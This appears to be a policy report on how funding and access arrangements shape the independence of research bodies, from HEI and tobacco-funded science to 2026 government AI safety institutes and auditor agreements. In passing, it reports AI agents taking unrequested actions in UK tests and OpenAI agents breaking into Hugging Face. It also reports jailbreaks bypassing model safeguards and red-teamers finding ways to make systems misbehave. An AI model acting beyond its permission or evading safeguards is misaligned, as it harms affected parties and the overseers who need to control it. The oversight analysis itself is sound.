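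The tobacco industry also had a say in public research. The US National Cancer Institute invited companies to help plan a programme to develop a less hazardous cigarette, because they knew more about the product and would have to make any new version. Those reasons were sensible, and AI companies' supporters give similar ones today. But a programme to improve the cigarette suited manufacturers much better than one to get people to quit.

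### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution, grew out of a dispute between vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A 1977 change to US law required the companies to test the health effects of their vehicles' emissions. Greenbaum (2022), then HEI's president, recalls in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* that the two sides were on poor terms and each produced "dueling, defensive science", and that the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed there had to be a better way. They launched the institute in 1980, with Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, as its first chair.

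The EPA and the vehicle industry typically provide equal shares of the Health Effects Institute's (HEI) core funding. Both must agree on its board, but the board appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. A research committee picks studies by open competition. A separate review committee examines each finished study and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the study and the commentary together, whichever side the results help, and takes no position on how the government should respond.

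The sponsors do influence the agenda. Every five years HEI writes a research plan meant to respond to their needs as well as other people's, and the sponsors can advise on priorities. But they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing individual studies. A truck maker could therefore argue for more research on diesel exhaust, but it couldn't choose a sympathetic researcher to do it or block publication of an unfavourable result.

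The best-known test of the arrangement was a dispute over a study of six US cities. In 1993 Harvard researchers who had followed about 8,000 adults reported that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on this study to set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

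The EPA, industry and Congress all called for a reanalysis. HEI appointed an outside team under the Canadian statistician Daniel Krewski and gave it full access to the data. The team checked the records, repeated the original calculations and tried other statistical methods. In 2000 it put the difference in death rates at 28 per cent, almost the same as before. It also found that the risk was lower among better-educated people, but the main finding stood. HEI was partly funded by vehicle makers, and its reanalysis confirmed one of the strongest arguments for regulating them.

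The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has continued to publish results that don't suit its sponsors. *HEI Annual Report 2025* describes a study finding that national tailpipe rules have probably reduced harm to newborns. Another study measured air pollution around oil and gas sites in three states and found that the industry's activity was the main source. *HEI Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and the American Petroleum Institute. A third study suited the industry better, suggesting that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps to limit exposure.

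### Why the two institutes differed

Joint funding is probably the most important difference. The tobacco companies that funded the council all wanted the same answer, so none had a reason to complain about a missing study. HEI's two main sponsors often wanted opposite answers, and each could be expected to notice if the other started to influence the work.

Having a separate committee judge the results also helps, because people who have chosen a study and supervised it for years may be reluctant to find that it failed. The promise to publish everything prevents sponsors from withholding disappointing results, as they often have done in drug trials.

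However, the industries also had different interests. Vehicle makers had something to gain from accurate research because the EPA was going to regulate exhaust whatever they did, and they could fit cleaner engines if the results were bad. The cigarette companies couldn't make their product safe, and admitting the harm would have exposed them to enormous legal claims. Even with the same committees and publication rules, a tobacco institute might have lost its funding after the first few studies, so these two cases can't show how much of the contrast came from the institutes' design.

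HEI has had critics too. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) examined the quality, credibility and cost-effectiveness of HEI's research after a congressional request. Some opponents of the EPA's particle limits never accepted the six-city reanalysis as a substitute for public data. The House science committee subpoenaed the data in 2013, thirteen years after Krewski's team reported on the reanalysis.

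Careful research can also become a reason to delay. In 1999 an HEI panel concluded that studies of railway workers weren't good enough to estimate the size of the lung cancer risk from diesel exhaust. That conclusion may have been right, but it was convenient for engine makers. In 2015 another HEI panel decided that newer studies of miners and truck workers were good enough.

A more recent problem is that the balance between government and industry funding depends on politics. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for HEI's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's contracts for HEI's energy research more than doubled to $5.1 million, so the agency still supplied over half of HEI's total revenue. But if a future administration cut those contracts as well, HEI would rely mainly on industry, even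 if its committees and rules stayed the same.

### What studies of research agendas have found

A 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues found 36 studies of how companies influence research topics. Nineteen compared the topics of research funded by different sponsors and found that industry tends to favour research on products and activities it can sell. The other 17 used internal company documents to describe how firms tried to reshape whole fields by funding topics that supported their legal and political positions.

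For example, a company that makes sugary drinks might pay for sound research on exercise. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites another study by Fabbri and colleagues, in which about 40 per cent of projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with physical inactivity and 10 per cent with highly processed food. Inactivity is bad for people, so the exercise studies could all be correct and the overall balance of research could still mislead. The figures would be more informative if compared with those for projects without industry money.

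The 2018 review mapped the existing research, so it can't be used to estimate the average size of the effect. A difference in topics also doesn't prove that the money caused it, since companies may look for scientists already interested in their products. The document studies provide stronger evidence of intent, but they cover only industries whose documents became public, often through lawsuits. The US tobacco cases alone released more than 70 million pages, and an industry with that many damaging documents is unlikely to be typical.

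Researchers disagree about how much industry ties skew university research in general. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies on both sides and notes that many rely on asking researchers, who may not notice what has influenced them. A researcher who spent twenty years moving from one funded topic to the next could sincerely say that no sponsor ever told them what to study. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of alcohol researchers' views, quotes one who complains that industry funds only certain kinds of issue and neglects many important questions. The complaint is informed, but the review treats it as opinion rather than measurement.

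### Centres where companies choose projects openly

The US National Science Foundation takes almost the opposite approach to HEI in its Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers. Companies pay yearly fees to join a centre at one or more universities, and these fees fund most of the research. Professors propose projects, and the member companies discuss them on an advisory board, then rate them or vote on which to support. The foundation helps pay to run the centre and has an independent evaluator follow the centre's work.

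The programme is meant to give companies a say, so their influence is open. This works well for shared technical problems. If ten manufacturers want a more reliable sensor, they have good reason to choose a capable team and to want an honest account of whether the sensor works.

The same vote would be a poor way to choose research on harm to outsiders. Suppose ten AI developers could fund either a cheaper way to detect hacking attempts or a study of whether their chatbots make lonely users more isolated. The first project would help all ten, and the second might lead to lawsuits. All ten could vote for the first without wanting to hide the second problem, and the centre would do honest and useful work on hacking. This model could suit AI companies that want to improve a test, but someone else would need to pay for research they don't want.

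### Technology money in universities

AI research has no equivalent of the tobacco archives, so the evidence on funding is thinner. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The share was higher when they also counted support earlier in a professor's career and past jobs at the companies.

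Four elite universities close to the industry probably have more of these ties than most universities. The researchers couldn't trace everyone's funding, and academics who list their grants may differ from those who don't. Their count shows that a panel of leading AI academics with no industry ties would be hard to find, but it doesn't show whether those ties changed what anyone studied. For example, a professor might have taken one small grant for work on image recognition ten years before criticising the company that funded it.

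In January 2019 Facebook pledged $7.5 million over five years to found an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. The university presented the institute as independent, but according to later German press reports about the contract, Facebook paid in yearly instalments and could stop without giving a reason. A director in that position might avoid an awkward subject in the months before a payment was due, even if Facebook never mentioned it. HEI's sponsors also renew their support, but only every five years, and half the core money normally comes from the regulator.

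### The Youth AI Safety Institute

The closest AI counterpart to these institutes is the Youth AI Safety Institute, which opened on 5 May 2026. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, apps and other media for families, set it up to test AI products that children use, publish the results and write safety standards. The institute also plans to build free tests that developers can run on their own models. Its funders include Anthropic, the social media company Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, as well as several charities and wealthy individuals, according to Common Sense Media's launch announcement (2026). The institute started with a budget of $20 million a year, more than the Frontier Model Forum's entire AI Safety Fund.

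The institute's published terms make it solely responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and give it full editorial independence. Its conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders or partner organisations from its board of advisers. In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026), Bruce Reed, who heads Common Sense Media's AI work, said that companies have no say in the tests, the results or what gets published. He also argued that Common Sense Media had earned its independence over twenty years of rating products, and said that companies "yelled at" it all the time.

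The main criticism is that the institute is funded by firms it will test. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, wished the institute luck but was "skeptical about the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". Common Sense Media also had an earlier relationship with one of those firms. In January 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to write AI guidelines for families and select "family-friendly" versions of ChatGPT (THE Journal, *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*, 2024).

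Five months after the launch, the institute gave OpenAI about the worst review it could. In August, OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it and keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

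The institute sent more than 4,000 prompts from test accounts before and after the new protections arrived, and child psychiatrists and a paediatrician reviewed the answers (KQED's *Keep Teens Off ChatGPT, Says Youth AI Safety Institute* (2026)). ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to refer teenagers to outside help in more than a quarter of the cases where the reviewers thought it should have. Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parent.

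According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI disputed this, saying that linking a parent's account can take several hours and that much of the alert testing happened before linking had finished. If so, the missing alerts are much weaker evidence of how the feature normally works, and OpenAI presumably has records that could settle this. The delay wouldn't explain the missed referrals. OpenAI replied that its own data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18, but that doesn't show how many teenagers who needed help didn't get it. OpenAI also confirmed that teenagers can leave the study mode their parents have set, and said this was deliberate.

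Whoever is right about the alerts, OpenAI clearly didn't get a lenient assessment in return for its money. That and the funding disclosure the institute printed with the assessment are good evidence for Reed's side. But this is only one assessment, and nobody yet knows whether the funders will keep paying. Common Sense Media rated Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk", but this is weak evidence of favouritism, since Claude may simply behave better with teenagers.

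The institute has some of HEI's safeguards but not all of them:

| | Health Effects Institute | Youth AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | The EPA and vehicle makers | Charities, wealthy individuals and technology companies |
| Who governs it | A board agreed by the EPA and core industry sponsors | Common Sense Media, with outside advisers |
| Who chooses the work | A research committee | The institute |
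| Who checks the results | A separate review committee, which publishes its comments | The institute, with help from outside experts |
| What it publishes | All results | What the institute decides to publish |

The AI companies have less formal power here than vehicle makers have at HEI, because board appointments don't need their approval. But no regulator shares the cost, and the institute's list of funders doesn't give amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much funding it would lose if the companies withdrew. A separate review committee might also have caught any problem with linked accounts before publication.

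Firms still choose which fields to pay for. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) called for an international institute for children's AI safety, and in November the company pledged $2 million to a research network on the subject. The research teams will control their conclusions and publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Those are good terms, and the research is badly needed, but the terms protect only studies that someone has decided to fund. A researcher who wanted to study a harm that interested no company would have to find the money elsewhere.

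## How far government AI safety institutes are independent of the firms they test

Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Taxes fund these institutes, so they don't need industry sponsors. But most of them still can't test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees, and the ministers in charge often want the same developers to invest in their country. Public funding also gives politicians a say over the testers, which politicians in the United States used repeatedly in 2026.

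### Four institutes compared

The UK and US institutes both date from November 2023. The EU AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act, followed in 2024, and Singapore built its institute from an existing research centre. The EU and Singapore budgets below come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG. The American figures come from an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

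| | UK institute | US institute | EU AI Office | Singapore institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government unit, no law of its own | Unit of the Commerce Department's standards agency, no law of its own | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act | Publicly funded research and testing centre |
| Who appoints the head | The government | The Commerce Department, but the White House has intervened | The European Commission | Its public-sector hosts |
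| Budget | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | €46.5 million to set it up | S$50 million (US$37 million) to set up its predecessor in 2022 |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal power since August 2026 | Voluntary |
| Industry money or membership | Companies give to a research fund it leads | Companies joined its research consortium | None known | Companies belong to a related foundation |
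| Who decides on publication | The institute, with companies for joint papers | White House officials stopped public reports in June 2026 | The European Commission | The institute and its testing partners |

The UK institute's budget is an estimate. According to the AP report, the US institute's $10 million is about an eighth of what its UK counterpart gets, which implies $80 million. Transformer adds half of the loan to the US figure, bringing it to $15 million, and puts the UK's funding at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million.

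None of the four institutes depends on fees from the firms it tests. Industry membership matters most in Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation develops testing tools. Its members include Google and Microsoft, which can influence the methods much as members of the Frontier Model Forum do, but a government agency set up the foundation and still helps run it.

### Why AI firms let the UK test their models

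The UK institute sees models early because developers choose to share them. The government told the House of Lords in June 2026 that developers respect the institute and that this "is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Some developers also told CFG that they picked the UK institute because it did the best work.

A firm that can pick its tester might pick a lenient one, as some polluting plants in Gujarat seem to have done, but OpenAI and Anthropic apparently wanted skilled help. Transformer reports that both companies' documents on several new models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute. A developer gains a lot from hearing about a security hole before criminals find it, but much less from a public statement that its model isn't ready for release, so it may not welcome that kind of finding.

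In 2025 ministers signed a memorandum with each of three companies for DSIT, the science and technology department that was then the institute's parent. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the two sides in general terms to continue their research on AI's capabilities and security risks. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), OpenAI's partnership with the institute "may" grow to include a new programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, goes further and offers the institute "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models.

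All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. If DeepMind withheld a model, the UK would have nothing to enforce.

Most of the text is about other things. DeepMind and the government would explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and DeepMind would try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. OpenAI might take part in AI Growth Zones, the government's sites for data centres. A minister who hopes to announce a new data centre has some reason to fear a harsh safety report shortly beforehand. The DeepMind memorandum sensibly rules out any advantage or disadvantage in bidding for government contracts, but it doesn't address the influence of a minister's hopes for investment.

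From August 2025 the department also had one senior official, the institute's founding director Oliver Ilott, responsible for both AI opportunities and the institute, according to *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, an official biography. There is no public evidence that Ilott or any minister asked the institute to soften a finding. Still, an institute that reported to Parliament, or to a department with no interest in attracting AI companies, would be easier to trust on this point.

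Because the institute has no law of its own, ministers can change it quickly. In February 2025 Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee by letter that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, which he thought better reflected its focus on risks with security implications. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A member of the Lords warned that the department's replacement would take 12 months to get going, "an eternity in AI" (quoted in Computer Weekly). By October the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, was announcing a renewed partnership between the UK and Canadian institutes (*UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

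### People who came from the companies

The AI Security Institute lists senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its technical staff. There are so few experts that it would struggle to avoid hiring from these firms. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and in August 2025 also became the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

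The top job at the AI Security Institute has gone to people from government. Ilott was a career official, and Adam Beaumont, who came next, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes him as a long-term government adviser on AI and technology. He had also founded a start-up, but it helped people with their household bills and has no obvious connection to the firms the institute tests.

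Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI before becoming the US institute's head of AI safety, and has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Nothing suggests that these moves affected a test. But the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would be worth considering for government testers too. Institutes could also consider stating publicly whether staff who came from AI companies still hold shares in their old employer.

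Some staff also do research with the companies. The UK institute and DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to share data and ideas and to publish jointly (AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*). One subject is how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it is pursuing the wrong goal. The work is useful, and outsiders would struggle to do it alone. But co-authors normally have to agree on wording, so DeepMind presumably has more say over these papers than over an ordinary test report.

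### Company money in the Alignment Project

The UK institute also leads the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers studying how to make AI systems act in line with people's goals. A consortium pays for up to £27 million in grants, according to a parliamentary answer from the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Amazon Web Services and Anthropic backed the project from the start. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would give $7.5 million (then about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total.

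OpenAI's grant doesn't pay for the institute's tests, so the testers would still receive their salaries if they published a harsh report on an OpenAI model. The grant is also less than a tenth of the institute's estimated budget for one year, which limits the harm if OpenAI took it back. OpenAI also said that its money wouldn't affect how the project chose its grants. The arrangement therefore threatens the institute's independence much less than if OpenAI paid it to test OpenAI's models.

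The companies could still have some influence. The institute's leaders may want the fund to grow and to avoid falling out with a large donor. The companies are also more likely to support research they want anyway, and every developer would like someone to solve alignment.

A newer project may involve much larger sums. In October 2026 the government announced a biosecurity laboratory with £100 million of public money, support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and up to £200 million in technology credits, according to Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity*. Credits usually cost a technology company less than their face value. But a laboratory that built its work around one company's models would find them hard to replace, and ministers might be reluctant to offend the supplier. This money is also for research, and nobody has suggested it pays for model testing.

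### How the UK lost its early access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A US official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute. Two days before the request became public, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched two versions of GPT-6, and reports suggested that the institute wouldn't get those either (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

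The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the UK early access without angering the White House (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for this. He was "very confident" that the UK could test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

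The institute kept its budget and staff throughout these weeks but lost access to the models. Public funding therefore doesn't secure a tester's independence when access is voluntary. The institute can buy access to a model after its release, like anyone else, but that is too late to influence the release.

The request came from the US government, and Anthropic said it was working with officials to widen access to Mythos 5.1 as quickly as possible, so it would be unfair to read the episode as companies punishing a critic. However, a developer that wanted to avoid the UK institute could use the same freedom.

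The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called in July 2026 for a dedicated UK regulator that could compel companies to provide models for testing and set conditions for their release (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Two years later, Narayan was still defending the voluntary system, though he declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

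The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues against turning the UK's existing AI safety institute into a regulator, because that would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. The concern is plausible, since a developer might explain a model's weaknesses much more openly to scientists who want to fix them than to officials who can fine it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal could partly avoid the problem, because a separate regulator could demand access to the model and leave the testing to the safety institute. But the developer would still worry about what the scientists told the regulator.

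A British law would not settle a dispute with the US government either. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). If British law had required Anthropic to hand over those models while the order was in force, the company would have had to break one country's rules. Anthropic would most likely have kept the models out of Britain until the two governments reached a deal.

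### Who controls the US institute

The US institute began under President Biden with close ties to industry. In February 2024 the Commerce Department launched a consortium to help the institute develop guidelines and testing methods. This gave the consortium's more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as well as universities and civil society groups, a way to influence those methods. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models for testing before and after release, and to do research with it.

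In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Testing continued, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of these agreements from its website without explanation. By October 2026 the body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

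Its leadership has been even less stable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the institute in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that one reason was the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the standards agency that houses the institute has since also been its acting director.

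Some people might instead have objected that Burns, fresh from Anthropic, would go easy on the company. A waiting period would address that worry and would apply equally to someone from OpenAI or Google. Removing someone partly because the White House dislikes their former employer gives every company a reason to stay in the White House's favour, including on matters unrelated to safety.

In June 2026 administration officials told the institute to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The Wall Street Journal reported that the pause would last while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, and that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials behind it (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The order calls for a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems. It lets the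 head of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the institute publish again as far as possible. In November the AP reported that the institute still wasn't publishing.

Some of this secrecy is as reasonable for hacking tests as for biological ones. But a blanket halt to publication also hides findings that wouldn't help anyone do harm, such as a measurement showing that a model is less reliable than its maker claims.

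In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited Kratsios to co-manage the institute six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions.

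Informal reporting lines are hard to check because the official chain of command stays the same. A White House adviser could suggest changes to a researcher's critical assessment by phone, and nothing in the institute's published structure would explain the final wording. The institute has a small budget of $10 million a year, and supporters of the change told the AP that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

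### Industry influence or political control?

On the public evidence, the 2026 changes at the US institute mainly show control by politicians. White House officials removed one director, halted publication of the institute's reports and moved its leaders closer to themselves. No account of these decisions names an AI company that asked for them. OpenAI publicly took the opposite position. It called for a stronger institute the week before news of the publishing halt broke, and later asked for the institute to have more money and support. OpenAI may have had its own reasons, since a respected federal tester might discourage states from passing stricter laws.

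But the two kinds of influence can combine. Transformer's account of the June restrictions on Anthropic's models describes a struggle among presidential advisers and several business leaders. The institute had apparently tested one of the models just days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little effect. A company that can reach the president's advisers does not need to win over the government's scientists. Some of the AP's sources similarly fear that the White House could mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also argues that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI.

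These fears are reasonable, but they are not the evidence that Carpenter and Moss require to establish capture. The best place to look for that evidence would be the documents behind the government's framework for testing models before release. The White House finished the framework in August 2026 without publishing it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It then refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders cannot tell which clauses the companies asked for without seeing the drafts.

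In the UK, by contrast, ministers have mostly left the institute's testing alone, and the institute has much more influence within government. The companies have leverage over it because they control the models and because the government wants other things from them. There is no proof that they have used this leverage to change a finding.

### The EU's power to demand access

Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without relying on the provider's goodwill. It can do so when the provider's documents aren't enough to show whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including source code. It can also bring in outside experts, who must be independent of AI providers. A company that refuses access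 risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so they have almost no track record. A formal demand could also stay confidential for some time. The threat of a demand may matter more than the number made, because a developer that knows the Commission can compel it to comply has less reason to refuse an informal request.

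Legal power is also of limited use without staff who know what to ask for. CFG harshly criticised the office's start in 2024. More than 104 days after its launch, the office still had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist. The UK institute's forerunner published its first progress report after 81 days, and had by then hired researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. These figures are now two years old and don't show how capable the office is today, but they suggest that hiring experts was harder than passing the law.

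CFG also warned that the office might struggle to win companies' trust while enforcing rules against them. The Tony Blair Institute raised the same objection, and the EU will be the first real test of it. If developers begin to send the office only what the law requires, while volunteering more to the UK institute, the objection will look much stronger.

The AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so a developer might avoid a test by releasing its model elsewhere first. The AI Office is also part of the European Commission, whose president has called for deregulation. The Commission can legally demand access to a model, but political leaders still influence how often it does so and how it uses the results.

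### Findings that companies might have disliked

Institutes have published some results unwelcome to the firms they test. In November 2024 the UK and US institutes reported on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US testers found that publicly available jailbreaks bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic continued to work with both institutes, and *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published later by AISI, described its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and ongoing. This is decent evidence that one critical finding doesn't end a firm's cooperation, although the institutes softened the criticism by noting that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

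In 2026 the UK institute also reported that AI agents had taken actions during its tests that nobody had asked them to take. The finding soon became part of the debate about whether testing should be compulsory, a debate that most developers would not have wanted to encourage.

In an earlier report, published in May 2024, the UK institute found that all five models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. It referred to the models only by colours, so readers couldn't tell which products to avoid. The institute may have thought that naming them would help attackers or make firms less willing to give it access, or that the comparison wasn't yet reliable enough.

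The US institute has been blunter about Chinese models. Budd praises it for reporting significant security flaws in DeepSeek's models. But anyone can download those models, so DeepSeek couldn't retaliate by withdrawing access, and American politicians of both parties welcomed the findings. The work took technical skill, but publishing it required less independence than publishing an equally harsh report on an American company's unreleased model would.

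The best-documented case of a withheld result also involves politics. In October 2024 the standards agency that houses the US institute helped run an exercise in which outside researchers attacked several AI systems, including one built on Meta's Llama model. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. Wired reported in August 2025 that the agency had finished a report on the exercise but never published it. People familiar with the matter said officials had feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

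No similar case has emerged of a company blocking an institute's report. This is only somewhat reassuring, because neither the institute nor the company would have much reason to disclose that a finding had been dropped after a private complaint. A public register of tests, like those for drug trials, would at least show outsiders which tests to ask about.

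## Who controls selection, access and publication in the 2026 agreements

Private evaluators and most government institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In the autumn of 2026, several developers promised outsiders much more access. The agreements that followed give evaluators more than they had before, but the companies still choose the evaluators, decide most of what they see and can remove a good deal from their reports.

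### From the September pledges to the December deadlines

After the public learned how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). By 22 September, OpenAI had published the subjects it wanted assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

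The White House accord followed on 29 September, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as signatories. Scribner and colleagues report that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described it as a voluntary statement of principles and that President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord contained four commitments but no dates. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November, and in early December the six signatories agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force. The list below is from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

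| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is complying |

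All of this is voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The commitment is only to hire an auditor, with no terms on what the auditor may see, who receives the report or whether the public learns anything. Desai had already complained that the accord doesn't define auditors' qualifications or independence. A company could apparently comply by hiring an accounting firm to review its paperwork or a research group to attack its latest model, and the two would learn very different things.

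The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because an auditor compares evidence with a stated requirement, but the companies don't need minimum standards until a month after they hire the auditor. The standards are internal, so each company can presumably write its own. An honest auditor might then report that a company had met all its standards even though they were weak.

OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of keeping its promises under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. If the agreements count as keeping those promises, a company can satisfy a promise to hire an auditor with a few short research projects, at least one of them unpaid.

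### OpenAI's four agreements

The four organisations are METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers or work against them. OpenAI chose them, and Mowshowitz thinks it chose well. But an evaluator that OpenAI did not choose would have no way to study the company's training runs.

METR's past work suggests that outside evaluators depend heavily on invitations from developers. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. The evaluations METR carried out without a company's involvement covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

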